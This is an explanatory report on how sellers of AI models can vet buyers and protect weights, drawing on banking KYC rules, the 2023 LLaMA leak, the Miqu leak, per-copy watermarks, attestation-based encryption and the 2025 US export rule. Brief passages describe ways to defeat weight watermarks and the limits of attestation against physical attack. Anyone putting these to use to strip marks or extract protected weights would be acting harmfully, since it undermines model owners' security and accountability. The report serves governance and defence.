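# Verifying who receives powerful AI models: sales of weights and API access

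## What a seller can know about a buyer

Buyer verification means checking who a customer is, who owns it and how it will use what it buys. Banks call this "know your customer" (KYC) and do it mainly to keep out money launderers and people under sanctions. Companies that sell powerful AI models face a related problem, and the banks' method is the obvious starting point. How well it works for them depends a lot on what they sell.

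### Weights and API access

An AI model consists of numbers called weights, often many billions, which its developer sets by training the model on data. Anyone who has the files containing the weights can run, copy and alter the model. A company can sell a model by handing over those files, and the buyer then runs the model on its own computers. Or the company can keep the files and sell access through an application programming interface (API). The customer's software sends a request over the internet to the model, which runs on the company's machines or on machines rented from a cloud company, and receives an answer.

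A seller of API access keeps a good deal of control. Every request passes through machines that the seller or its cloud partner runs, so one of them can log what each account sent and when. The seller can cap the number of requests, refuse some kinds of request, or reserve its strongest models for customers who pass added checks, as OpenAI has done with its verified access tiers since 2025. It can also close an account to end the customer's ability to use the model, which is called revocation. The customer still has every answer it received before the account closed.

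A developer that sells weights loses most of the oversight that API access gives it. The buyer can run the model unmonitored, pass the files on, or retrain the model until it no longer refuses anything. The seller can still enforce its contract in court against a party it can find, and it can rely on any technical protection built into the files, such as encryption that unlocks the weights only on a processor that can prove it runs approved software. Without such protection, the seller can revoke access only by asking the buyer to delete its copies. If a developer publishes its weights for anyone to download, there is no buyer to check.

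Sellers worry about several harms. An attacker can use a capable model to find flaws in other people's software and write code that exploits them. Someone trying to make a biological weapon might use a model to get expert help they would otherwise lack. A rival can copy a model's abilities by training its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation, or can run the weights if it obtains them. A company under sanctions can use a front to obtain a product that the seller may not lawfully supply to it.

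Knowing the customer's name is much more useful against some of these risks than others. It is nearly all a seller needs to comply with sanctions, since selling to a sanctioned buyer is unlawful however innocent the use. A hacker may well have a valid passport and a clean record, so the seller will learn more from what he asks the model to do.

### How banks check a customer

The usual reference is a set of standards from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that combats money laundering and terrorist financing. Under Recommendation 10 (FATF, 2012), a bank should identify the customer and verify that identity from reliable, independent sources. It should also identify the beneficial owner, the person who actually owns or controls the customer, and understand what the customer wants the account for. After that, it should keep checking that the customer's transactions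 fit what it knows about the customer. Neighbouring recommendations cover sanctions and records. Countries write the details into their own law, and the American rules are specific enough to show what each step involves.

Before opening an account, a US bank must obtain the customer's name, address, identification number and, for an individual, date of birth. Americans must give a taxpayer number, while foreigners can give a passport number instead. This is the rule in force in July 2026, as published in *Customer identification program requirements for banks* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations.

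Next the bank checks these details against evidence, until it can form "a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer". The evidence may be a passport or driving licence for an individual, or certified articles of incorporation or a business licence for a company. The bank can also verify identity without documents, for instance by comparing what the customer has said with a public database or by asking other banks for references. A business licence is decent evidence that a company exists, but the bank learns very little from it about the people behind the company.

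The bank may finish this check within a reasonable time after opening the account. FATF allows a similar delay where the bank can manage the risk. An API seller could probably also finish its check after opening an account, because it can put tight limits on new accounts and cut off a customer who turns out to be a fake. A seller of weights can't safely wait, because if the check fails after delivery, the buyer already has the files.

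For a corporate customer, the bank then looks for the beneficial owners. Under eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers*, these are every individual who owns 25 percent or more of the company, directly or indirectly, plus one person with significant responsibility for running it. A person's indirect holdings are added together. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that administers the rule, gives an example in its *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026). Betty owns 20 percent of a customer through one company and 16⅔ percent through another, so she holds 36⅔ percent and counts as a beneficial owner. Carl and Diane hold 16⅔ percent each, so the bank need not ask about either.

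Screening against government lists comes next. The identification rule in the eCFR covers only lists of known or suspected terrorists and terrorist organisations. Wider sanctions lists bind American banks and software companies through separate law. The ownership step matters in large part because a list check compares names, so it works only if the barred party's own name appears in the file.

A customer can give any answer it likes about intended use, but the answer becomes useful later, when it can be compared with the customer's behaviour. If a customer that described itself as a bakery starts to receive large transfers from abroad, its bank has a reason to ask why. A model seller has a similar reason if a customer that signed up to build a customer-service assistant sends page after page of questions about breaking into networks. An API seller is arguably better placed than a bank to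 notice such a mismatch, because it can read the requests themselves if its contract lets it keep them, whereas a bank mostly sees amounts and counterparties. However, a legitimate security tester may send much the same requests as an attacker. A seller of weights cannot make this comparison, because it does not see what the customer does after the sale.

These checks have to leave a record. An American bank must keep a customer's identifying details for five years after the account closes. It must also keep, for five years after making them, records describing each document it relied on, the results of its other checks, and how it resolved any substantive discrepancy. FATF adds that transaction records should be detailed enough to reconstruct individual transactions. The equivalent for a model seller would be a record of what it transferred, to whom, when, on what evidence of identity and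 under what terms. API logs can extend that record for as long as the customer stays, but the record of a weights transfer ends on the day of delivery, so that entry's accuracy matters more.

As a last step, a bank that can't complete the checks should decline to open the account, or close it if it is already open, and should consider reporting the customer to the authorities. The American rule also requires the bank to set in advance the terms on which a customer may use an account during verification.

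At each step, a bank checks a customer more thoroughly if it sees more risk. That flexibility seems sensible for AI too, since the same laboratory may sell a weak model to students and a very strong one to a few security firms. But it also means that two sellers can both claim to "verify" their customers while doing quite different checks.

### Four questions that one check seldom answers

A seller might want to know whether the identity is real, whether the applicant is that person, who controls the applicant, and who will use the model. These questions are easy to confuse.

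The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from NIST, the US standards agency, distinguish "validation" from "verification". Validation means confirming that a piece of evidence is genuine and accurate, and verification means confirming that the applicant is the person it was issued to. A stolen passport passes validation because it is genuine. To catch the thief, the seller has to compare the applicant with the passport, for example by matching a live image of his face to the photograph.

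The guidelines set three levels of assurance for this work. At the lowest, the process should stop automated mass enrolment and invented identities. The middle level requires more evidence and stricter checks of ownership, and it should also stop basic forgery and the use of stolen documents. At the highest level, a trained agent meets the applicant on site and collects at least one biometric characteristic, such as a fingerprint. A seller can therefore be very confident about these two questions if it is willing to make customers travel. But the guidelines apply only to natural persons, and they don't cover whether an applicant is suitable for a service, so a seller that has confirmed an applicant's identity must still decide whether to sell to him.

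The banking rules on control are weaker than they first appear. FinCEN explains that a bank need not investigate a customer's ownership structure independently. It may rely on what the person opening the account says about the owners, unless it knows of facts that would reasonably call this into question. The bank must verify the identity of each owner the customer names, for which a photocopy of a document is enough, but it can miss an owner the customer leaves out. Even an honest customer's answers can leave gaps. If five investors each own 20 percent, they all fall below the threshold, and the bank records only the person in charge. The rule also excludes many types of customers, including companies listed on a US stock exchange.

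In February 2026, FinCEN announced that banks no longer have to repeat the ownership check whenever an existing customer opens another account. A bank must still do the check when a customer opens a first account, when it learns of facts that cast doubt on the earlier information, and otherwise as its own risk procedures require. The change saves customers paperwork, but a seller of AI models that copied it would need another way to notice a change of owner, since a rival could buy a small company for its approved account.

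An identity check ties a person to an account at enrolment, but it doesn't establish who will use the model, because that person can give somebody else the password the same day. The problem is worse when the buyer is a company, since the users may be its staff, its contractors, or customers using a product built on the model. To identify the end user (the person or organisation that actually uses the model), a seller has to trace access through a chain of businesses, but it usually has a contract only with the nearest one.

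### From the laboratory to the end user

In a hypothetical case, a laboratory offers its model through a cloud company. A software firm with forty employees, which makes booking systems for dentists, buys access through a cloud account. The firm then hires a contractor in another country to build one feature and emails him an API key, a string of characters that a program sends with each request so that the cloud company can bill the right account. The cloud company holds the logs. Under its contract with the cloud company, the laboratory receives only a list of business customers and their monthly totals.

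| Party | What it knows about the next one | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | The cloud company's identity, owners and contract terms; beyond that, the software firm's name and monthly total | That the cloud company checked the firm properly |
| Cloud company | The firm's registration, payment details and stated use; the text and time of each request under its key | That the firm knows who is sending the requests |
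| Software firm | The contractor's name, his bank details and perhaps a copy of his passport | That he keeps the key to himself and uses it only for the booking system |

The laboratory knows only the firm's name and has never heard of the contractor. The cloud company can read his requests, but the only identifying information it sees is the firm's key and a network address that he could easily disguise.

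Suppose the contractor lends the key to a friend who wants help breaking into a hospital's network. Every identity check in the chain may have been correct. The firm exists, its director is who she claims to be, and its owners are two retired dentists. The only trace of the friend is in the logs, which contain questions about hospital firewalls from a dental booking project. If the cloud company notices, it can disable the key and then ask the firm, which can ask the contractor. If the laboratory had instead sold the firm the weights, and the contractor had copied the files for his friend, there would be no log to check and no key to disable, and quite possibly nobody would ever find out.

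Banks face the same difficulty in correspondent banking, where one bank carries out payments for another bank's customers. Under FATF's *Guidance on correspondent banking services* (2016), the correspondent checks the other bank, monitors the payments that come through it, and asks for information about particular transactions when something looks unusual, but has no duty to check each person behind those payments. Many banks had feared that they did have this duty, which was one of several reasons they were dropping whole countries and classes of client. Under a similar approach to AI, the laboratory would vet the cloud company carefully, and whoever holds the logs would watch for trouble and ask questions down the chain.

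Banking standards are stricter in two situations that look closer to the contractor's. The first is when a bank lets another bank's customers use an account directly, an arrangement called a payable-through account. Under Recommendation 13, FATF expects the correspondent bank to satisfy itself that the other bank has checked those customers and can supply their details on request. The second is when an agent opens an account for somebody else. American banks must then identify the person behind the agent, according to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*. The agent rule would be much less effective against a buyer who keeps quiet about acting for somebody else than against one who admits it.

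The contractor sends his requests straight to the model, so the payable-through account seems the better comparison. By that standard, the cloud company would require the software firm to know everyone who holds a key and to provide their names when asked. A contract could reasonably include this requirement, but the firm might not carry it out well. An American bank may rely on another institution's identity checks only if a federal regulator supervises that institution and the institution certifies every year that it has an anti-money-laundering programme and will carry out the checks. Nobody supervises how a maker of dental software vets its contractors. Customer-identification duties for cloud companies, on which US officials have worked since 2021, would help the cloud company identify the firm, but not necessarily the firm's contractor.

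## LLaMA, 2023: weights sent to approved researchers

In February 2023 Meta, the company that owns Facebook, released the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers whose applications it had approved. Meta charged nothing, but like a company that sells weights, it had to choose whom to trust with files it could not take back. About a week later, anyone could download the weights. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

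### How researchers got the files

Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (24 February 2023) announced the model in four sizes, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters (roughly, weights). Meta wanted researchers without large computing budgets to be able to study such models. It offered access to academics, industry research laboratories, and people affiliated with government and civil society organisations. It said it would decide case by case, but gave no criteria for choosing among applicants in these groups.

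An applicant filled in a Google form. If Meta approved the request, it emailed the applicant a signed link, a web address containing a code that the server accepts as proof of permission. The researcher pasted the link into a short script from Meta's *LLaMA* code repository and ran it to download the files.

The questions on Meta's form are less clear. *LLaMA is a model reserved for research*, a page on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, may reproduce the form's introduction. It refers to approval of the applicant's "use case", so Meta presumably asked for one. Meta turned some people down. 80 Level's *Meta's AI Language Model LLaMA Gets Leaked* mentions industry researchers and well-known enthusiasts who complained that Meta had declined them for no apparent reason.

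Recipients also had to accept Meta's *LLaMA LICENSE AGREEMENT*. They could use the model only for non-commercial research, and they promised not to pass it to anyone on a government list of restricted parties. They could not transfer the licence without Meta's written consent, and it ended automatically if they broke any of its terms. Meta could sue a recipient who did so, but the model files would still work after the licence ended.

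### The leak and Meta's response

On Friday 3 March, someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. The files spread through BitTorrent, a system whose users send one another pieces of a file, so no single host can withdraw it. 80 Level reported that the leaker also proposed a change to Meta's own code repository that would have replaced the application form with the BitTorrent link.

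Shawn Presser, a developer who posts as shawwn, found a script among the leaked files that still contained the unique link Meta had sent to the leaker. The link still worked, and Presser published a download script that used it and fetched all four models, about 235 gigabytes, in 98 minutes. Meta closed the link a couple of hours after he published the script, but Presser had copied the files to other storage and pointed his script there. He also quoted a user who claimed to be running the largest model on one rented processor for $1.50 an hour.

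If Meta had kept a record of which applicant received which link, it could have traced the link to an applicant. But this wouldn't have proved that the applicant used it, since a colleague or an intruder in the applicant's mailbox could have done so. In its statement to Vice, Meta named nobody. It said that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended its release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. Fortune (2023) reported that week that Meta was not retreating from open research.

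Meta tried to remove copies. In *Legal issue(s)*, a Hugging Face employee, osanseviero, announced that Meta had asked the site to take down a page as an unauthorised distribution. On 20 March a contractor acting for Meta (2023) sent a copyright notice about Presser's repository to GitHub, the main site for sharing code. GitHub applied the notice to that repository and every copy derived from it, 403 in all. A takedown notice can work well against a company that hosts files, but it could not stop the thousands of private computers already exchanging them. Another public copy of the smallest model, on Hugging Face, came with a request that people use it only if Meta had approved them.

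On 6 June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to ask how many researchers the company had approved, by what criteria, and with what safeguards against redistribution (U.S. Senate, 2023). They also asked whether Meta had considered offering an API, or a restricted environment on its own machines, instead of handing over the weights. In the senators' view, Meta's vetting and safeguards "appear to have been minimal" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse*, 2023).

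It is hard to show that the leak did much damage. The senators expected fraud and malware, but the uses they could cite by June included automating conversations on Tinder. Presser argued that people had also called a model with 1.5 billion parameters dangerous, and that it had caused no widespread harm. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, was more worried, telling CyberScoop that Meta had ended up in the worst position, with a model still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious person who looked for it. Presser's argument seems reasonable for LLaMA, which was weak by later standards, but it depends on what the model could do, and he allowed that a release like this might become dangerous within ten years. The approval process would have been no better at containing a more capable model.

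### How correct approvals can still end in a leak

Even if Meta had checked every applicant perfectly and approved only genuine researchers with real projects, one of them might still have had a badly secured server or a student who copied the files for a friend. Meta needed every recipient, and everyone around each recipient, to keep the files safe indefinitely.

The risk grows with the number of recipients. Let p be the probability that any one recipient leaks, so that the probability that this recipient does not leak is 1 − p. If there are n recipients and they leak independently, the probability that none of them leaks is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. Therefore:

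P(at least one leak) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 0.1 percent, each recipient looks very safe, but the total risk climbs quickly:

| Recipients (n) | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.99% |

These numbers are invented. Nobody has measured p for the researchers Meta approved, and n was not public, so the senators had to ask for it. The only public figure is Meta's count of access requests, which had passed 100,000 by the time it released the next version, Llama 2, in July 2023.

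The formula also assumes that leaks are independent, which is probably false. If many recipients keep their copies on the same university cluster, one break-in exposes all of them, and the chance of at least one leak is lower than the formula gives for the same p. Recipients will also differ in p, their individual chance of leaking. A single recipient with a 20 percent chance of leaking puts the total risk at 20 percent or more, however careful the others are.

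A developer can reduce p by vetting more strictly or n by approving fewer people. With 1,000 recipients, reducing the risk to 1 percent would require a p of about 0.001 percent, or one in 100,000. An application form is unlikely to identify people that reliable, and even less likely to establish that their colleagues are. Cutting the list to ten recipients would also reduce the risk to 1 percent, with p still at 0.1 percent, but most of the researchers Meta wanted to help would not get the weights.

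### A leak from one of Mistral's first customers

Weights can also leak when a company gives them to only a few customers. In January 2024 a model called "Miqu 70b" appeared on 4chan, and early tests put it level with or ahead of Mixtral, the strongest open model from the French company Mistral, as The Decoder reported. On 31 January Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it, in a post reproduced by Dataconomy (2024). Some users had guessed that Mistral leaked the model deliberately as a stunt, according to VentureBeat.

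Mensch said this was an old model that Mistral had retrained from Llama 2 so that the company could start working quickly with "a few selected customers". If "a few" meant ten and p were 0.1 percent, the chance of a leak would have been about 1 percent. Perhaps Mistral was unlucky, but p may well be much higher than 0.1 percent when the recipient is a company with many employees. One case can't settle this, especially one that is known only because the model leaked. Mistral had presumably identified its customer correctly, but an employee of that customer chose to publish the files, and Mistral may never have heard of that person.

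Mensch said that the leaked copy was watermarked, meaning that Mistral had hidden a recognisable pattern in it. He did not explain how Mistral read the pattern or whether each customer's copy carried a different one. Somebody had also quantised the copy, rounding its weights to make the files smaller. If Mistral identified the model by its watermark, the watermark had survived that rounding.

### Marking each recipient's copy

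A developer can make every copy slightly different so that it can trace a leak. It can nudge chosen weights up or down in a secret pattern, too little to affect the model's answers, or train each copy to give its own odd reply to a secret prompt. The developer needs the leaked files to check for a weight pattern, but it can check for a secret reply by sending the prompt to any service it suspects of running the model. Both methods require an accurate record of who received each copy, because the mark identifies only the copy.

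A longer pattern makes a match stronger evidence. Ten up-or-down choices would be enough to label 1,000 copies, since 2^10 is 1,024, but then almost any random pattern would match one of them. With 64 choices, and assuming that an unrelated file's pattern is random, the chance that it exactly matches one of 1,000 assigned patterns is about 1 in 18 quadrillion. If the developer allows for damage by accepting matches with up to six of the 64 choices wrong, the chance of a false match is still only about 1 in 220 million.

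A good match is strong evidence of which copy leaked. It doesn't show who leaked it, for the same reason the link in the LLaMA files didn't. A thief who breaks into a customer's server steals a copy with that customer's mark. In a dispute, the customer might also claim that the developer leaked the copy itself, since the developer knows every mark. A developer that wants to rely on marks in court would benefit from having a third party keep a dated record of them.

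A mark also can't stop anyone from running the model or passing it on. It can prevent a leak only by deterring a recipient who knows about it and has something to lose. This might deter a company with a valuable contract, but an employee who thinks leaking the model would help the public may not consider the mark.

Further training damages a mark more than rounding does. Rounding moves each weight a little, while training can move many weights in directions the developer did not foresee, and someone who suspects a mark can train the model specifically to disturb it. In the example above, once training has changed about half of the 64 choices, the pattern looks no different from chance. Two recipients can disturb their marks more easily by comparing copies, because any difference between the files is part of a mark, and averaging the two values blurs it. Repeating the pattern across many more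 weights makes it sturdier but does not rule out either attack. Finding a mark is therefore good evidence that the leak came from that copy, but a developer learns very little from finding none.

### What a download form establishes

After the leak, Meta offered Llama 2 for free but kept the application form. Download links now expired after 24 hours and a set number of downloads, according to Meta's instructions. These limits would have shut off Presser's shortcut sooner, but a recipient who had downloaded the files could still share them.

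By June 2026, Meta's *Request Access to Llama Models* page required an applicant's legal name, date of birth, email address, country, organisation and job title. For downloads through Hugging Face, Meta's *Hugging Face* guide says the applicant supplies information, accepts the licence and waits up to a few days for a review. A form like this gives Meta a working email address, an accepted contract and a name to compare with sanctions lists. But an applicant who would lie about his purpose can also lie about his name, so Meta would still have to do the validation and verification that NIST describes.

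People who answer honestly may be refused and then find another way to get the model. On a Hugging Face forum, a user called Ricardo complained that he had been denied Llama 2 without a reason or a way to appeal. One reply pointed him to another publisher's copies, which required no form and had content that was "basically the same". Another person in the discussion had been refused on Hugging Face and then downloaded a later Llama model directly from Meta. These anecdotes are unverified, but they are what one would expect when the same files are available in several places and only some require a form.

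### When an open model can do the same work

Vetting also achieves less if people can download a different model that is nearly as good. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, put the lag at 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks for two Chinese models. If these estimates hold, even perfect vetting delays an excluded user by only months. Meta similarly shortened the delay from its own vetting by releasing Llama 2 less than five months after it began to vet applicants for LLaMA.

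A lag of a few months can still matter a great deal. If a model is good at finding flaws in software, the approved customers can use the time to repair their systems before attackers have an equivalent tool. The lag for a particular danger may also be longer than the average, because an open model can match a closed one on most tests and remain well behind at, say, planning a long attack. And a seller that must obey sanctions may not supply a barred buyer, even if that buyer could download an equally good model the same day.

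## Closed weights on a customer's own servers

A developer can install a closed model on a customer's machines in a form that runs there but is hard to copy, unlike the files Meta and Mistral handed over, which would run on any suitable computer. The main buyers are organisations that want a strong model and can't send their data to somebody else's computers. NVIDIA, which makes the chips for many of these installations, names the public sector, healthcare and financial services. The seller can usually be very sure who the buyer is, but may see little or nothing of what the buyer's staff do with the model.

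### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory, in New Mexico, is one of three laboratories that look after the US nuclear arsenal. In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories*, OpenAI committed to working with Microsoft to put o1 or another o-series reasoning model on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer. Researchers from the other two laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share it. Los Alamos planned to move Venado to a classified network for this work.

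Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was on that network and running the model o3 by 28 August 2025. Its planned uses included research on how plutonium ages and on guardrails against biological threats. NNSA (2025), the government agency responsible for the laboratory, published the same news that day.

The model runs on Venado's own processors, so a copy of the weights must be on the machine or on storage attached to it. A contractor manages the laboratory for the government, so nearly everyone who can get near the machine works for the customer. Los Alamos did not say in its announcement whether OpenAI had encrypted the weights, what OpenAI can see, or how the company could end the arrangement. Classified networks normally have no link to the internet, so OpenAI probably can't read the requests as it can for an API customer, unless it has staff with security clearances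 on site.

OpenAI has little need to check who owns this customer, but it has much less information about who uses the model. OpenAI counts about 15,000 scientists across the whole national laboratory system. Only some of them have access to Venado, and presumably the three laboratories decide which.

### Gemini on customers' premises

Google offers something similar as a standard product. Google Cloud describes Google Distributed Cloud as a fully managed system that ranges in size from one server to hundreds of racks. The customer can connect it to the internet or run it "air-gapped", with no outside connection, and can buy the Nvidia machines from Google or another supplier. When SiliconANGLE (2025) covered the release in August 2025, the available models included Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro.

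Other companies stand between Google and the user. Dell sells servers for the system, and Cirrascale, a cloud company, began offering Gemini this way in April 2026. According to TechIntelPro's *Cirrascale Brings Gemini On-Premises via Google Distributed Cloud* (2026), customers run the model on their own infrastructure in Cirrascale's data centres, so "on-premises" can mean in a third company's building. Google then has to consider whether Cirrascale's technicians, as well as the customer's staff, could tamper with the machine.

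Cirrascale promises customers that their data never leaves their own infrastructure. SiliconANGLE reported that the customer also gets the audit logs and sets the access controls. If an employee uses Gemini to plan a break-in, his employer holds the evidence and may not want to share it. Google presumably receives enough information from a connected installation to maintain the system, but it receives nothing from an air-gapped one unless somebody physically carries the data out.

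Google accepts this loss of oversight because it has another way to protect the weights. The processors support confidential computing, which keeps part of the memory encrypted with keys that only the processor holds. Even an administrator with full control of the machine sees only scrambled data there. The Paypers' *NVIDIA teams up with Google Cloud to bring AI reasoning to businesses* points out that this hides the customer's prompts and training data from outsiders and the model from the customer. According to Dell, the model and data stay encrypted as they move from system memory to the memory of the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most of the arithmetic. The customer therefore has the weights in its building but can't read them.

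### How a seller ties weights to a machine

Products differ in the details, but a protected deployment usually works like this:

1. The seller encrypts the weights with a secret key, which it keeps on a key server. It can then ship the encrypted file by any route, because nobody can use the file without the key.
2. The customer starts its machine. The processor computes a hash of the software that will run in protected memory, including the program that operates the model. A hash is a short fingerprint, and changing one character of the software produces a different one.
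3. The key server sends the machine a random number. The processor writes a report containing that number, the hash and a new public key whose private half exists only in protected memory. It signs the report with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. This signed report is the attestation, and the GPU produces one too.
4. The key server checks the signatures against the manufacturer's certificates and the hash against the seller's list of approved software. It also checks the random number, so that nobody can reuse an old report from a machine that has since changed.
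5. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the weights' key with the public key from the report and sends it. Anyone who intercepts the message can't open it, because the private half never leaves protected memory.
6. The program in protected memory decrypts the weights and starts answering requests. The disk still holds only the encrypted file.

If the customer alters the program to save the decrypted weights to disk, the program's hash changes, the check in step 4 fails, and the key server sends nothing. The same check stops the customer from retraining the model to remove its refusals, unless the seller has approved software that allows retraining.

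The seller can also keep some of the power to revoke access, which Meta lost when it sent out LLaMA. It can write the approved program to stop after a fixed time unless the key server renews its permission. If permission lasts 30 days, a seller that drops a customer waits at most 30 days for the model to stop. A shorter period gives the seller more control but makes a broken connection more likely to stop the customer's work.

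Air-gapped machines are harder to handle because they can't contact the seller. The seller could install a key server on site in tamper-resistant hardware, or staff could carry the attestation out on a disk and bring the reply back. Either way, the machine needs a clock that the customer can't set back, because otherwise the customer could keep the 30 days from running out.

### What attestation leaves open

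A valid attestation proves that a genuine chip has loaded particular software, but not who is using it. The attestation would be the same whether the requests came from a doctor, a contractor or a thief with the doctor's password. The approved program can require a login and keep a log, but the customer issues the logins, so the seller still depends on the customer to know its own staff.

The signature also doesn't show where the machine is. A customer could pass every check and then ship the server abroad. The seller can roughly estimate the machine's location from how long it takes to reply. A signal travels at most 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a machine whose reply arrives within two milliseconds of the request can't be more than 300 kilometres away. This works only for connected machines, and a slow reply is weak evidence that a machine is far away because networks are often slow.

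Researchers have broken protections of this kind on servers they could physically handle, and Intel and AMD replied that their designs do not cover an attacker with physical access to the machine. That exclusion is reasonable for a cloud company, whose customers never enter the building, but it is a bigger problem here because a customer that runs the model on its own premises always has physical access. Attestation is probably a good defence against a remote intruder or a curious administrator. The seller still has to rely on having chosen its customer well, because a customer with enough money, time and laboratory equipment could break the protections.

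### What a useful transfer record would hold

Suppose a developer lends an encrypted model to a hospital group. The hospitals keep the logs, so the developer's own record matters most if the weights later turn up somewhere else. A good record might look like this:

| Entry | Hypothetical example | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The hospital group, its owners, the signed contract and the evidence checked on 3 March | Whether the owners have changed since |
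| Copy identifier | Copy 17, the hash of its encrypted file and the secret mark in its weights | Who took the copy, if it leaks |
| Machine | Serial numbers of the processor and eight GPUs, and the address of the server room | Whether the machine is still there |
| Key releases | 3 March, 2 April and 2 May, each with the attestation that the machine sent | What anyone asked the model in between |
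| Permitted users | 240 named radiology staff, on a list that the hospitals update monthly | Whether one of them shares a login |
| Deletion | A technician's signed certificate and the log from wiping the drive | Whether another copy exists |

The developer can trust the records of key releases most, because its own server makes them. They show when each machine received permission to run the model, and under which version of the software. The list of users is only as reliable as the hospitals' own records. A developer that wants more information could contractually require the hospitals to log who asked what, and to show those logs to an auditor if something looks wrong.

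Proof of deletion is the weakest entry because a customer can't prove that it has no copy left. The wiping log covers one drive and would not include a backup made the night before. If the files are unprotected, as Meta's are, a deletion certificate gives the seller little more than the customer's word.

If the developer and the customer's machine both destroy the encryption key, every encrypted backup becomes useless, wherever it is. Somebody could still have extracted the key or the decrypted weights while the model was running. The attestations are decent evidence that the approved software did not let this happen, but they can't rule out a physical attack on the chip. At a classified site, the seller may not be able to examine the drives, since such sites rarely release storage that has held secrets.

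### The licence requirement of January 2025

Even a seller with good security and careful records may need its government's permission to send weights abroad. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs most US export controls, created a licence requirement for closed weights in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). BIS argued that exporting an advanced model carries some risk of theft even when the buyer is vetted and the destination is a close ally, because stolen weights can be "copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously".

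The new control had the classification number 4E091. It covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each weight and each token, a word or piece of a word in the training data. A model with 500 billion weights and 34 trillion tokens of training data would therefore be just above the line:

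6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.4 × 10^13) = 1.02 × 10^26

BIS did not require a licence for open weights, since US export rules do not apply to published software. It also exempted some closed models above the threshold. According to National Law Review, a closed model was exempt if training it took fewer operations than training the most advanced published model. The effective threshold would therefore rise whenever someone published a more advanced model.

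Developers who built on an open model were also mostly exempt. The control applied to them only if their additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the operations used to train the most advanced open model, whichever was higher. If training that model had taken 2 × 10^26 operations, the limit would have been 5 × 10^25. A developer could work out for itself whether its model was covered or ask BIS to confirm that it wasn't.

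The rule added no restrictions on API access, so a foreign company that could not obtain the weights could still send requests to the same model on American machines. BIS was mainly concerned with where the weights were stored.

### Who could receive the weights

The licence requirement applied to every destination. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the rule's text in an online archive of AI policy, also contains an exception for companies based in the United States or 18 friendly places, including Australia, Canada, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. For any other end user, BIS would presume that it should refuse the licence.

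| Buyer and location of the server | Position under the rule |
|---|---|
| French company, server in France or Brazil | No licence needed if the facility meets the security conditions |
| Brazilian company, server in Brazil | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
| French subsidiary of a Brazilian company, server in France | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
| French company, server in China | Exception unavailable, licence needed |

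A seller therefore had to know its buyer's ultimate parent as well as the server's address. BIS wanted to know where the parent company had its headquarters. FinCEN's 25 percent threshold would not have established this, because it identifies people with large shareholdings.

A sale inside the United States is not an export, so the deployment at Los Alamos would not have needed a licence for the sale itself. However, US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's country, called a deemed export. The rule exempted permanent regular employees of companies based in the United States or the 18 friendly places. Without this exemption, a laboratory might have needed a licence to let some of its own engineers handle the weights.

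BIS also claimed authority over some weights made outside the United States. The licence requirement applied to any large enough closed model that a foreign developer trained on advanced chips subject to US controls, and to fine-tuned or quantised versions of that model.

### Security conditions and the exporter's duties

To use the exception, an exporter had to ensure that the buyer would store the weights in a facility that met three sets of conditions, most of which concerned the building, the network and the staff. The data centre had to meet a demanding US government standard for cloud security, and an accredited outside assessor had to certify this every year. It could have no windows in the server area and needed either a 24-hour guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. The operator had to vet everyone with unescorted access and run a programme to detect insiders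 who might steal or misuse the weights.

The operator also had to log use of the system and keep the weights on devices that no other organisation used. To guard against slow theft through the model's own connections, the operator had to limit how much data each connection could send out. Any connection fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months could offer only a narrow, carefully reviewed API.

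Many ordinary installations would have met that description. One trillion weights at one byte each take up 10^12 bytes, and six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so the limit is roughly 63,000 bytes a second. About 160 simultaneous users would reach it if each received 400 bytes of text a second. The condition seems to have been a sensible way to stop staff from copying files out through a general-purpose connection while leaving the model usable.

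The exporter's duties were lighter. It had to classify the model, establish where the buyer and its ultimate parent were headquartered, confirm that the facility complied, and keep records of exports made under the exception. A company that shipped advanced chips under the same exception had to obtain a signed undertaking from the recipient not to pass them to prohibited users, but the rule did not require one for weights.

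BIS also warned cloud companies that when they trained a controlled model for a customer based outside the United States and the 18 friendly places, they should ask whether the customer meant to export the weights. If so, the company had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to apply.

### From non-enforcement to removal

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, and until 15 January 2026 to meet the three sets of security conditions. On 13 May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it planned to rescind the rule. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Jeffery Kessler, the head of BIS, told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule.

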